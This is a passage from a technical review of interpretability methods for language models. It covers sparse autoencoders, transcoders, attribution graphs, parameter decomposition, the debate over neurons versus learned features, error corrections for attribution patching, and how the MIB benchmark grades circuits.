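The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises feature activity, so only a few features are active on any one token. In its one-layer model, Anthropic replaced 512 neurons with about 4,000 features, including ones for Arabic script and DNA sequences.

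A transcoder is similar in design to an SAE, but it predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input. It can therefore stand in for the block's computation, whereas an SAE only describes activations that the model has already computed.

With both methods, the reconstruction is never exact, and the remaining error can carry information that the model uses. The features can also be flawed. For example, a feature for words that begin with S may not activate on "short" because training has given that word its own feature, which also represents its first letter.

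A convincing label is also weak evidence that the network learned the feature. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that SAEs and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics showed apparent responses to social emotions in a dead salmon. Researchers can guard against such false findings by running the same method on an untrained network and checking that the trained one gives better results.

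### Attribution over learned features

Because each learned feature has an activation, it can replace a neuron or head in the formulas for attribution patching. Samuel Marks and other researchers did this in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, a paper from 2024. Their method has three steps:

1. Run the model on the original and contrast inputs, and use SAEs to split the output of each attention block, each MLP block and the residual stream into features plus an error.
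2. Estimate the effect of replacing each feature's activation $f_i$ with its contrast value $f_i'$, using $(f_i'-f_i)\,\partial M/\partial f_i$ or a version that averages the gradient over several points. The error terms get scores too.
3. Keep everything above a threshold, then score the connections between the remaining features in a similar way.

The main test was subject-verb agreement, where a model has to continue "The parents" with "are" and not "is". In Pythia-70M, a small language model, about 100 features accounted for most of the behaviour, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. This was strong support for learned features at the time. (The researchers also used the method to remove unwanted features from a classifier.)

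The method finds features that matter on average across many pairs of sentences. *Circuit Tracing* (Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and others, 2025) presents Anthropic's attribution graphs, which instead trace the model's computation on a single prompt and don't need a contrast input.

To make a graph, the researchers first build a replacement model in which transcoder features replace all MLP neurons. Each feature in their cross-layer transcoder takes input at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. One feature can therefore replace a chain of near-copies in successive layers. For an 18-layer model, the largest replacement model's predicted next token matched the original's on about half of the test prompts.

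Half is too low for explaining a particular answer, so the researchers adapt the replacement model to each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt, save its attention weights and normalisation divisors, and hold both fixed, as *XAI for Transformers* does. At each layer and token, they also add the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's output as a constant. The adapted model reproduces the original's activations and output exactly on that prompt.

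Fixing all these quantities makes the path between any two features linear. The input to feature $t$, before its non-linear function, is therefore a plain sum:

$$z_t = b_t + \sum_s a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of an earlier node $s$, and $w_{s\to t}$ is the sum of the effects of all the linear routes from $s$ to $t$, through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads. The edge from $s$ to $t$ has weight $a_sw_{s\to t}$. This formula has the same form as the one for the curve detector in InceptionV1, except that the sources can be in any earlier layer.

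A node in the graph can be a prompt token, an active feature, a likely next token or an error. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because nothing in the replacement model explains them. If they supply much of the input to an important feature, the graph shows that much of that input is unexplained.

A full graph is too large to read, so the researchers prune it. They take absolute edge weights, rescale them so that the edges into each node add up to 1, and multiply them along paths to estimate each node's influence on the output. Removing the least influential nodes typically makes the graph about ten times smaller and loses about a fifth of the influence. The researchers then group features with similar meanings by hand.

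In the last step, the researchers suppress or strengthen a group of features in the original model and check whether later features and the answer change as the graph predicts. They need this test because the replacement model gives the right answer on this prompt by construction, so its agreement with the original is not evidence that the two work the same way.

### From Dallas to Austin

A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applies attribution graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. In one example, the model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would probably work out that Dallas is in Texas, then recall the capital of Texas. A language model might do the same, or it might simply associate Dallas with Austin.

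The graph indicates that the model does some of both:

- The token "Dallas" activates features for Dallas, which activate features for Texas.
- The words "capital" and "state" activate features for those ideas, which activate features that promote naming a capital.
- The Texas features and the naming features both activate features that promote the answer "Austin".
- A weaker connection runs directly from the Dallas features to the Austin ones.

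If the model uses an intermediate step that represents the state, changing that step should change the answer in a predictable way. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features found on a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the intermediate step because a direct association between Dallas and Austin would not predict Sacramento.

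The method is less successful than this example suggests, as the researchers reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Because the method fixes the attention weights, its graphs cannot show why a head attended where it did, a drawback it shares with relevance propagation. *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) tries to explain this in GPT-2 by training extra transcoders on the signals that determine where each head attends.

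### Splitting the weights

SAEs and transcoders are separate models, so their features depend partly on how researchers train them. Parameter decomposition tries to avoid this by splitting the network's own weights. Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and others introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, a 2025 paper. It writes the list of all the network's weights, $\theta$, as a sum:

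$$\theta = \sum_c P_c$$

Each component $P_c$ is as long as the whole list, so it can include weights from several layers. There are endless ways to write $\theta$ as a sum, and APD searches for one in which few components are needed for any one input and each is as simple as possible. To decide which components an input needs, it scores them. For a network with one output $f$, the score is the size of

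$$\sum_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta_j}\,P_{c,j}$$

Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD) scores each component by gradient times activation, with weights in place of activations. It then runs the network with only the highest-scoring components and adjusts all of them to bring the output closer to the original network's. In a toy network that stores five features in two dimensions, APD found one component for each feature.

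APD was expensive and sensitive to its settings, and its gradient-based scores suffered from saturation. Its successor, stochastic parameter decomposition, changed both the components and the scores. Each component is now a piece of a single weight matrix that responds to one direction and writes to one other:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{\mathsf T}$$

This takes far less memory. A small trained network predicts how important each component is on a given input, as a number $g_c$ between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies each component by a random number between $g_c$ and 1 and penalises any change in the output. A component with an importance of 0 must therefore be wholly or partly removable even when other components are scaled down at the same time. The new method thus uses direct interventions instead of a gradient estimate.

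Neurons already provide one such split of a matrix, since each row of weights into an MLP block belongs to one neuron. Parameter decomposition can therefore help test whether neurons are the right units. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) notes that VPD, a later method in this line, found fewer active pieces in MLP layers than there are neurons. With superposition among neurons, one would expect more pieces than neurons.

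### A test with supervised directions

SAEs, transcoders and parameter decomposition all look for units without being told what to find. Distributed alignment search (DAS) starts from a proposed algorithm, as causal abstraction does, and searches for directions in an activation vector that play the same role as one of its variables, such as the carried 1 in addition. If the rows of $R$ are the candidate directions, the intervention is

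$$h_{\text{new}} = h + R^{\mathsf T}(Rh' - Rh)$$

This replaces the component of the original activation $h$ along those directions with the corresponding component of the contrast activation $h'$, leaving the rest of $h$ unchanged. Training adjusts $R$ to make the model's answers after the intervention match the algorithm's as often as possible.

For example, the original input might be 17 + 25 and the contrast 30 + 47. Only the original requires carrying a 1 from the ones column. If DAS has found the carried digit, the intervention should change the answer from 42 to 32.

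Mueller and colleagues compared DAS with SAE features in one track of their benchmark. They also tested the plain coordinates of the residual stream, which require no second model. A trained mask selected which coordinates or SAE features to replace. Besides addition, the tests used multiple-choice science questions, with one variable for the position of the right answer and another for its letter. For example, the original question might label its options A to D, while the contrast question has its right answer second, labeled X. Replacing the position should then produce "B", and replacing the letter should produce "X".

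The table gives the percentage of interventions with the predicted result, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| Variable | Model | DAS | Coordinates | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer letter | Gemma-2 2B | 88 (94) | 82 (99) | 70 (89) |
| Answer letter | Llama-3.1 8B | 88 (99) | 85 (100) | 74 (94) |
| Answer position | Gemma-2 2B | 76 (88) | 63 (80) | 54 (70) |
| Answer position | Llama-3.1 8B | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 55 (67) |
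| Carried digit | Gemma-2 2B | 31 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) |
| Carried digit | Llama-3.1 8B | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) |

DAS usually did best, and SAE features did no better than coordinates in most rows. DAS did not do best on addition in Gemma-2, but every method did poorly there. The model may not use a carried digit, in which case better units would not help.

The results are stronger evidence against SAEs than for neurons. Mueller and colleagues use "neuron" for any coordinate of any activation vector. These coordinates come from the residual stream, where no non-linear function acts on them one at a time, so there is little reason to expect each of them to have a meaning. A mask can also select many coordinates that together contain the variable, so a set can give good results even if its members are hard to interpret. DAS, meanwhile, can only find variables that somebody has already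 thought of.

### The case for neurons

There is a stronger case for treating the neurons inside an MLP block as natural units, because the block applies its non-linear function to each of them separately. Rotating their activations would therefore change what the network computes. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons with SAEs used the wrong neurons. Those comparisons used the coordinates of the MLP block's output, after the last set of weights has mixed the neurons together.

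When the subject-verb test was repeated on Llama-3.1 8B, circuits built from the true neurons were about a hundred times smaller than those built from output coordinates. SAE features still had a small advantage over neurons when both were scored with integrated gradients, but it disappeared with RelP. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, and removing them removed nearly all of the behaviour. The apparent advantage of learned features therefore came partly from the choice of coordinates and partly from the scoring method.

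Arora and colleagues also traced the Dallas question in the chat version of Llama-3.1 8B. They used high scores to pick out 257 neurons, then selected 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups matching those in Anthropic's graph. Multiplying a group's activations by a constant changed the top answer for every group except the one for the idea of a state. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing a single neuron for naming capitals could switch the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions.

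Selecting 23 neurons out of 257 by their descriptions makes the circuit look tidier than it is. The interventions are better evidence because they test whether the neurons affect the model's answer. Researchers make a similar selection when they group features in attribution graphs by hand.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), an essay by Nick Cammarata, makes the much broader argument that researchers, including Cammarata, misread the early evidence for superposition. Cammarata led the work on curve detectors and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire. In the well-known InceptionV1 example, a car detector passes its information to neurons that mainly detect dogs, but Cammarata found that no later neuron recovers the car from that combination. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, the neuron for cats and cars responds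 to a V shape that both have.

Cammarata's alternative explanation is that neurons start with one meaning and extend to related ones. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", extended to "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would think they were unrelated.

In modern language models, a neuron's activation can be negative as well as positive, and Cammarata counts the two signs, or poles, separately. Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B suggested that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Counting poles instead of whole neurons can raise the share with one job, because a neuron with a different job at each pole counts as two single-job poles. The percentage also depends on how broadly a job is defined and whether weak activations count.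 Cammarata acknowledges this and treats the number as a rough guide.

A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), provides more systematic evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLP sub-blocks. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in these sub-blocks to zero on each pass raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron they studied, and a second model used the description to predict when the neuron would fire. The predictions were right 95% of the time, but the test was made easier by using random text for comparison, which seldom contains what a given neuron detects.

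A harder test simulated the neuron's activation on each token from its description. Replacing strong activations with these simulated values restored 73% of the recoverable performance lost by removing the neuron. This tests whether the description captures what the rest of the network uses from the neuron, which matters more for an explanation than recognising the right kind of text.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examine what neurons contribute as well as what makes them fire. An MLP neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1 8B fires for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for the author of a Gospel. It promotes "John" both times, which explains the seemingly arbitrary pairing. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1%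 of the time or less.

They also found that neurons' outputs keep roughly the same meaning in most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of these represented something related to the fact. A fact can therefore be spread over many neurons and still be stored in a readable form.

The choice of evidence matters for the "John" neuron, which is polysemantic when judged by its inputs but has one function in the mechanism that produces the next word. Explaining how the model distinguishes a Gospel from a computer program requires looking at other neurons.

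### The case for keeping learned features

Researchers who favour learned features can accept many of these findings and still argue that neurons are inadequate. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) raises the underlying concern that a neuron contributes to several features of a computation, and that its contribution depends on the context. A description of its usual role may therefore be wrong for the prompt a researcher is trying to explain. Evidence that a neuron has one dominant role reduces this concern but does not remove it, since the prompts that most need explaining are often unusual. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to the Goodfire work, similarly stresses that researchers want to use interpretability to predict behaviour in unexpected situations.

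Another problem is the number of neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in prediction error to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if each of those neurons had a perfect description, nobody could read all the descriptions. Arora and colleagues concede that even their much smaller circuits have too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

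The low share in the Goodfire model also depends partly on which neurons are counted. That model has an extra sub-block that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it intact. inneratom-ai calculated that their procedure keeps about 18% of the active neurons, instead of 7.8%, when this sub-block is included.

Neurons also cover only part of the network. The 37,000 MLP neurons of GPT-2 small all write to a residual stream with 768 entries, so their output directions must overlap. Linsefors expects superposition in the stream but not among the neurons, because the stream requires more compression and superposition everywhere would create too much noise. If that is right, researchers could use neurons as the units within MLP blocks but would still need learned directions to describe what the stream carries between them.

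Overlap in the stream is also a problem for learned features. Two features can have a large connection just because one's output direction happens to resemble the other's input direction, even if the model never uses the connection. Turner and colleagues call these interference weights and note that they would remain even with a perfect set of features. Neurons write to the same stream, so reading a circuit from their weights alone has the same problem. Scoring connections on actual prompts helps because it excludes those between neurons or features that are not active together.

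Even the use of directions as units is open to doubt. Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a language model toward four different tasks when added at four different strengths. The paper, *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, also reports pairs of vectors that each steer toward one task but together steer toward an unrelated one. Hewitt searched for vectors with these properties, so the results do not show that the features a model normally uses behave this way. They do show that a direction's effect at one strength can be a poor guide to its effect at another, which is a problem for any score that relies on a linear estimate.

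Some critics think the dispute over units matters less than it seems. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. His figure is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because a nearly complete dictionary of what each neuron does could still leave almost everything about how neurons work together unexplained.

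### What would settle the dispute

The most useful experiment would compare neurons and learned features using the same model, prompts, scoring method and number of units. Arora and colleagues come close for subject-verb agreement, but they note that *Circuit Tracing* never tested its own method with neurons in place of transcoder features. The comparison should include prompts that the researchers did not use to choose the units, and should count the error terms against the learned features. Otherwise, part of a small feature circuit's success may come from an error term that nobody can interpret.

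Descriptions also need a stricter test. People or models that have not seen the results of intervening on a unit should use its description to predict what happens when researchers change it, including on unusual prompts. Running the same test on random directions and untrained networks would show how much of the success comes from flexible labelling. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to check the 90% figure, which would help with the part of the claim that relies most on judgement.

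These experiments can establish how many units of each kind a behaviour needs and how well the units' descriptions predict the effects of interventions, but not which unit is best for every purpose. DAS is a sensible choice for someone who already suspects that a model carries a 1 and wants to know where, but it is no use for discovering unexpected steps. Neurons or transcoder features are better starting points for that. A whole attention head may be enough to explain where information about "John" moves, but not which property of the name the head moves.

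For now, there is a good practical case for trying MLP neurons first, since they need no second model and leave no reconstruction error. It is still unclear whether learned features add enough to justify the second model and the error. The evidence for MLP neurons is of little help in choosing units for the residual stream or attention.

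## How closely attribution scores match interventions

Researchers can score all their chosen units with a few passes through the model. But a gradient-based score only predicts the effect of replacing a component's activation, and a large model has too many activations to check every prediction. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that a 70-billion-parameter model has about 2.7 billion neuron activations on a 1,024-token prompt. Researchers have since made the predictions for single components much more accurate, but they have found it harder to turn accurate scores into a good circuit.

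### The error of a straight-line estimate

Attribution patching assumes that the output $M$ changes at a constant rate as an activation moves from its original value $a$ to its contrast value $a + \delta$. Taylor's theorem shows what this leaves out:

$$M(a+\delta) - M(a) = \underbrace{\nabla M\cdot\delta}_{\text{estimate}} + \underbrace{\tfrac12\,\delta^{\mathsf T}H\delta}_{\text{curvature}} + \underbrace{\Phi(\delta)}_{\text{remainder}}$$

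The left side is the true effect of the patch. $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives, which measure how the gradient changes. $\Phi$ contains the terms of third order and above.

Take $M(a) = a^2$, with $a = 1$ and $\delta = 1$. The true effect is $2^2 - 1^2 = 3$. The gradient at 1 is 2, so attribution patching estimates 2. The second derivative is 2, so the curvature term is $\tfrac12 \times 2 \times 1^2 = 1$, and adding it gives the right answer. (It is exactly right only because $a^2$ has no higher-order terms.)

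Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, turn this into a warning sign that requires no patching. Their reliability score is the size of the curvature term divided by the size of the estimate:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^{\mathsf T}H\delta|}{2\,|\nabla M\cdot\delta|}$$

In the example, the reliability score is $2/(2\times 2) = 0.5$. Despite the name, a high score indicates an unreliable estimate. A score near 0 suggests that the estimate is sound, and a score near 1 means that the omitted term is as large as the estimate and could reverse its sign.

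For a vector with 768 entries, the Hessian has nearly 590,000, but the correction uses only the product $H\delta$. Software can compute this product by differentiating the single number $\nabla M\cdot\delta$ once more, so the full calculation takes about three times as much computation as attribution patching. When $\delta$ is large, Zhang and Wang divide the change into $K$ smaller steps and correct each one. The bound on the remaining error then shrinks in proportion to $1/K^2$.

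### Where the error comes from

Zhang and Wang conclude that most of the error in attribution estimates comes from how the rest of the network responds, rather than from a neuron's own non-linear function. They compared the curvature of that function with the curvature of the model's output. The output's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimates with the neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750%, far worse than no correction.

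This comparison is less decisive than it looks. For a neuron with input $z$ and activation $a = f(z)$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d^2M}{dz^2} = \frac{\partial M}{\partial a}\,f''(z) + \frac{\partial^2 M}{\partial a^2}\,f'(z)^2$$

The formula multiplies the neuron's own curvature, $f''(z)$, by the output's sensitivity to that neuron. Zhang and Wang used $f''(z)$ alone. Sensitivity differs greatly between neurons, so the correlation could be close to zero even if the rest of the network added no curvature.

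Some of their other results suggest that the neuron's own non-linear function matters. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35% when they patched neurons before this function and 4% when they patched them after it. Their explanation is more convincing for attention heads. They patched each head's output after the softmax, so any non-linearity that could cause an error had to be further downstream.

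It makes sense to score MLP neurons by their activation after the non-linear function, because plain attribution patching is already fairly accurate there.

### How much the correction helps

The table shows the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The last column is for integrated gradients, calculated for one head at a time.

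| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | Too expensive |
| Gemma-2 2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | Too expensive |

On Llama-3.1 8B, the largest reduction in error was 82%, on IOI. The reduction on factual prompts was only about 8%. The contrast inputs may explain part of this difference, since the IOI pairs swap a name while the factual pairs replace a word with a random token. On Pythia-410M, a single correction overshot and doubled the error.

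Integrated gradients and the five-step correction should both approach the true effect as the number of steps grows. In the factual results for Gemma-2, they agree with each other almost exactly, but both differ from the patching result by about 40%. More steps would probably not close that gap, so something other than curvature may be causing it.

Even when the average error is modest, a single bad estimate can change which components a researcher finds. Head 4.11 of GPT-2 small belongs to the IOI circuit. Its true effect was 0.77, the seventh largest of the 144 heads, but attribution patching estimated it at 0.17 and ranked the head 27th. The second-order correction raised the estimate to 0.40 and the rank to 12th. The head's reliability score was 1.32, so a researcher would have had good reason to check the estimate.

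### Repairs for particular failures

Kramár and colleagues had already identified two situations in which attribution patching misses important components. Their method, AtP\*, has a separate repair for each.

Gradient-based attribution can underestimate an effect when attention is saturated. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens, and its weight on one of them is $1/(1+e^{-z})$. On the original input $z = 10$, so the weight is almost 1. On the contrast input $z = 0$, so the weight is ½. The true change is about −0.5, but the estimate from the gradient at $z = 10$ is only about −0.0005 because the curve is nearly flat there. AtP\* avoids this problem by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using gradients only for the layers after them.

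A single second-order correction would help little here, changing the estimate to only −0.003, because the curvature at $z = 10$ is also tiny. However, the reliability score would be about 5, so the estimate would at least look suspicious. Correcting in five steps would give −0.45.

An attribution score can be far off when a component's direct effect on the right answer nearly cancels its indirect effect through later layers. If the direct effect is 1.0 and the indirect effect is −0.9, the total is 0.1. Overestimating the indirect effect by 10% makes it −0.99 and reduces the total to 0.01, a tenth of its true value. To address this, AtP\* repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocks the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. A component with two large opposing effects then keeps a high score.

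GIM, from *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025), targets a form of self-repair. When several tokens carry the same information, less attention to one means more attention to the others, so the output hardly changes and the gradient is close to zero. GIM leaves the model's forward pass alone but makes three changes to the backward pass:

- It calculates attention gradients from a softmax with more even weights.
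- It treats the divisor in normalisation as a constant.
- It halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two signals.

The changes to normalisation and multiplication closely resemble the rules that RelP takes from relevance propagation.

Zhang and Wang compared these repairs on Pythia-410M, using their own implementation of AtP\*. Across all attention heads, the error was 4.4% for attribution patching, 2.9% for AtP\*, 2.6% for GIM and 1.0% for the second-order correction. But for the five most important heads, GIM was worse than attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. On IOI in GPT-2 small, GIM raised the error from 18% to 55%.

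GIM's weaker match with individual patching experiments is a serious drawback for predicting the result of a patch, but GIM has a somewhat different purpose. It is meant to remove the influence of compensation, while activation patching measures a component's effect after the rest of the network has compensated for the change. The two results should therefore differ, most of all where compensation is strong. Researchers who want to find redundant components may still prefer GIM.

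### Learning the errors from a few measurements

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, October 2026) proposes measuring the effects of a few components exactly and using the errors in their attribution scores to correct the other scores. This works if the errors have a pattern. Zhang et al. found that a few components cause most of the error, that many errors on the same prompt have the same sign, and that a component's error tends to recur on similar prompts.

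Their method, Guided-AP, handles a single prompt as follows:

1. Score every neuron in a layer with attribution patching.
2. Sort the neurons into eight groups by the size of their scores, and patch a few from each group.
3. Add the median error of this sample to the estimates of all unmeasured neurons.
4. Spend the remaining measurements on the neurons with the highest scores.

The median describes the typical error better than the mean does because a few errors are very large. If the sample's errors are 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.90, the median of 0.03 is close to the error for most neurons, but the one large error raises the mean to 0.20, which is not close to any of the five.

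On Gemma-2 9B, with 256 measurements per layer, Guided-AP had 17% to 26% less error than measuring only the highest-scoring neurons with the same computing time. The sample of measured neurons has to be representative. When the researchers used the errors of the highest-scoring neurons to correct the others, the error rose in eight of nine tests.

Both approaches, however, found nearly all of the ten most important neurons. Guided-AP is useful for getting accurate scores across a whole layer, but it adds little if the goal is only to find the most important neurons.

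The researchers also used errors from earlier prompts to correct each head's average effect on new ones. For factual completion, this reduced the error by 75% to 79% in two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. These figures are not directly comparable with the single-prompt results because the baseline here is uncorrected attribution patching, which used no exact measurements. Where the correction helped, it made up for the computation it required only after an estimated 500 to 2,700 prompts.

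It can also increase the error, as it did by 52% on IOI in Qwen2.5-7B. This probably happened because the researchers had measured heads mainly on prompts where the heads' scores were high, and the errors on those prompts were not typical.

### Score, flag and measure

These methods fit together into a practical workflow:

1. Score every component with attribution patching.
2. Flag the doubtful estimates, for example those with a reliability score above 0.3.
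3. Patch the flagged components and the highest-scoring ones to measure their effects exactly.
4. Patch random groups of the remaining components to check for large effects that the scores missed.

Measuring only the highest scorers would remove false positives but miss components like head 4.11, which can be found only with the flag. The random groups come from Kramár and colleagues, who use them to put a statistical limit on the likely size of any missed effect.

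Zhang and Wang propose a version that uses less compute by applying the second-order correction to flagged components instead of patching them. On IOI in GPT-2 small, correcting only those components gave 97% of the improvement from correcting all of them, with 28% of the compute.

In Pythia-410M, flagging estimates at a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of those that were wrong by more than half, but nearly two-thirds of the flagged estimates had smaller errors than that. False alarms only waste some computing time. The missed errors are more concerning, and they are a stronger reason to include the random groups.

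This workflow is often unnecessary for attention heads, because there are few enough to patch individually. Zhang and Wang did this for all 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1 8B to check their estimates. Attribution scores become essential for neurons, learned features and connections, which are far more numerous. Even GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections in the graph that circuit researchers commonly use.

### How MIB grades circuits

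Attribution scores alone do not determine which connections researchers should include in a circuit. The usual way to choose them is a greedy search that starts at the output and works backward, repeatedly adding the highest-scoring connection that feeds into a component already in the circuit. The search then removes any connections that are not on a path from input to output.

Choosing only the most positive scores would leave out harmful components such as the negative name movers, so *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) selects by absolute size instead. The circuit track of *MIB* grades circuits in two ways. If $f(k)$ is the faithfulness of a circuit containing a proportion $k$ of the model's connections, then

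$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1-f(k)|\,dk$$

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well circuits do the task, so higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far their behavior is from the whole model's, so 0 is best. Mueller and colleagues approximate both using circuits of ten sizes, ranging from 0.1% of the connections to all of them.

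If every circuit had a faithfulness of 1.2, CPR would be 1.2 and CMD would be 0.2. On IOI in Gemma-2 2B, EAP-IG reached a much higher CPR of 3.2, which means its circuits favoured the right name about three times as strongly as the whole model does.

Both measures give most of their weight to large circuits. Circuits with at least half of the connections account for half of each integral, and circuits with under 1% of the connections account for less than a hundredth. A ranking whose circuits do nothing until they include more than half of the connections would get a CMD of about 0.75, the same as random scores get on IOI in GPT-2 small. A good CMD is therefore weak evidence about circuits small enough for a person to study.

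The track covers IOI, two-digit arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), which come in an easy and a hard set. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, all small by current standards. Mueller and colleagues report CMD only for models that do reasonably well on a task. These are some of the results:

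| How connections or components were scored | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Llama-3.1 | Easy ARC, Gemma-2 | Easy ARC, Llama-3.1 | Hard ARC, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over inputs | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
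| EAP-IG, averaging over activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.37 |

Scoring connections works much better than scoring whole components, partly because *MIB* counts a component as all of its outgoing connections. On IOI, the three ways of scoring connections get almost the same, nearly perfect results, so IOI is no longer much use for comparing them.

The methods perform differently on the hard science questions. Plain EAP does best, which is surprising because EAP-IG should estimate each connection's effect more accurately. Results depend on the model as well as the difficulty of the task, since the same easy questions gave much better circuits in Gemma-2 than in Llama-3.1. A method's success on IOI is a poor guide to how well it will work on a more realistic task.

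### Circuits with a known answer

No one knows the correct circuit in a naturally trained model, so Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to perform IOI with a circuit they had specified in advance. They then checked whether each method gave the connections in that circuit higher scores than the rest. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen connection from the circuit scores higher than a randomly chosen one from outside it. Random scores should give an AUROC of about 0.5.

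The EAP variants scored between 0.71 and 0.81, compared with 0.44 for random scores. Gradient-based scores therefore reflect real structure, but they contain many errors. At 0.71, a connection outside the circuit ranks above one inside it more than a quarter of the time.

The version of EAP-IG that averages over inputs did best overall on the natural models but worst of the EAP variants on the model with the planted circuit. One planted circuit is too little evidence to decide which test to trust, and a circuit that researchers design may be tidier than one that develops in ordinary training. Still, the disagreement is a reason not to rely on CMD alone.

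### Combining methods and dropping unstable connections

BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, held a competition based on *MIB* in 2025. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. No method won on both measures, but two strategies were especially promising.

Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, suspected that different methods favour different parts of a model, so averaging their scores might cancel some of the bias. They averaged scores from EAP, both versions of EAP-IG, and edge pruning, a slower method that trains a mask to select which connections to keep. Across three pairs of model and task, average CPR rose from 1.59 with EAP-IG to 1.83 with the averaged scores, while average CMD stayed at 0.03.

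Averaging only the three gradient-based methods left average CPR at 1.59, and edge pruning that started from EAP-IG scores reached 1.75 by itself. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from adding a different kind of method, since the gradient-based methods share many errors and averaging cannot remove an error they all make.

The other strategy was to drop connections with unstable scores. A positive score means a connection helps with the task, and a negative score means it hinders it. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) calculated EAP-IG scores on ten samples of the same task. On IOI in GPT-2 small, 9.1% of connections had a positive score on some samples and a negative score on others.

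The average score of such a connection may be mostly noise. Nikankin and colleagues therefore resampled the training data repeatedly and kept only connections whose scores were reliably positive or reliably negative. In validation tests, this raised CPR for all six combinations of model and task but made CMD worse for four of them. For Qwen-2.5 on IOI, CMD rose from 0.03 to 0.28.

Arad and colleagues suggest that removing unstable connections may make a circuit behave more like the whole model. These tests mostly suggest the opposite. The filter is good at finding connections that consistently help, but a model may also depend on connections that help with some sentences and hinder with others. Nikankin and colleagues used the filter only when they wanted a high CPR. To improve CMD, they instead required a minimum share of positive connections, which gave small and uneven gains.

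### Why accurate scores can produce a poor circuit

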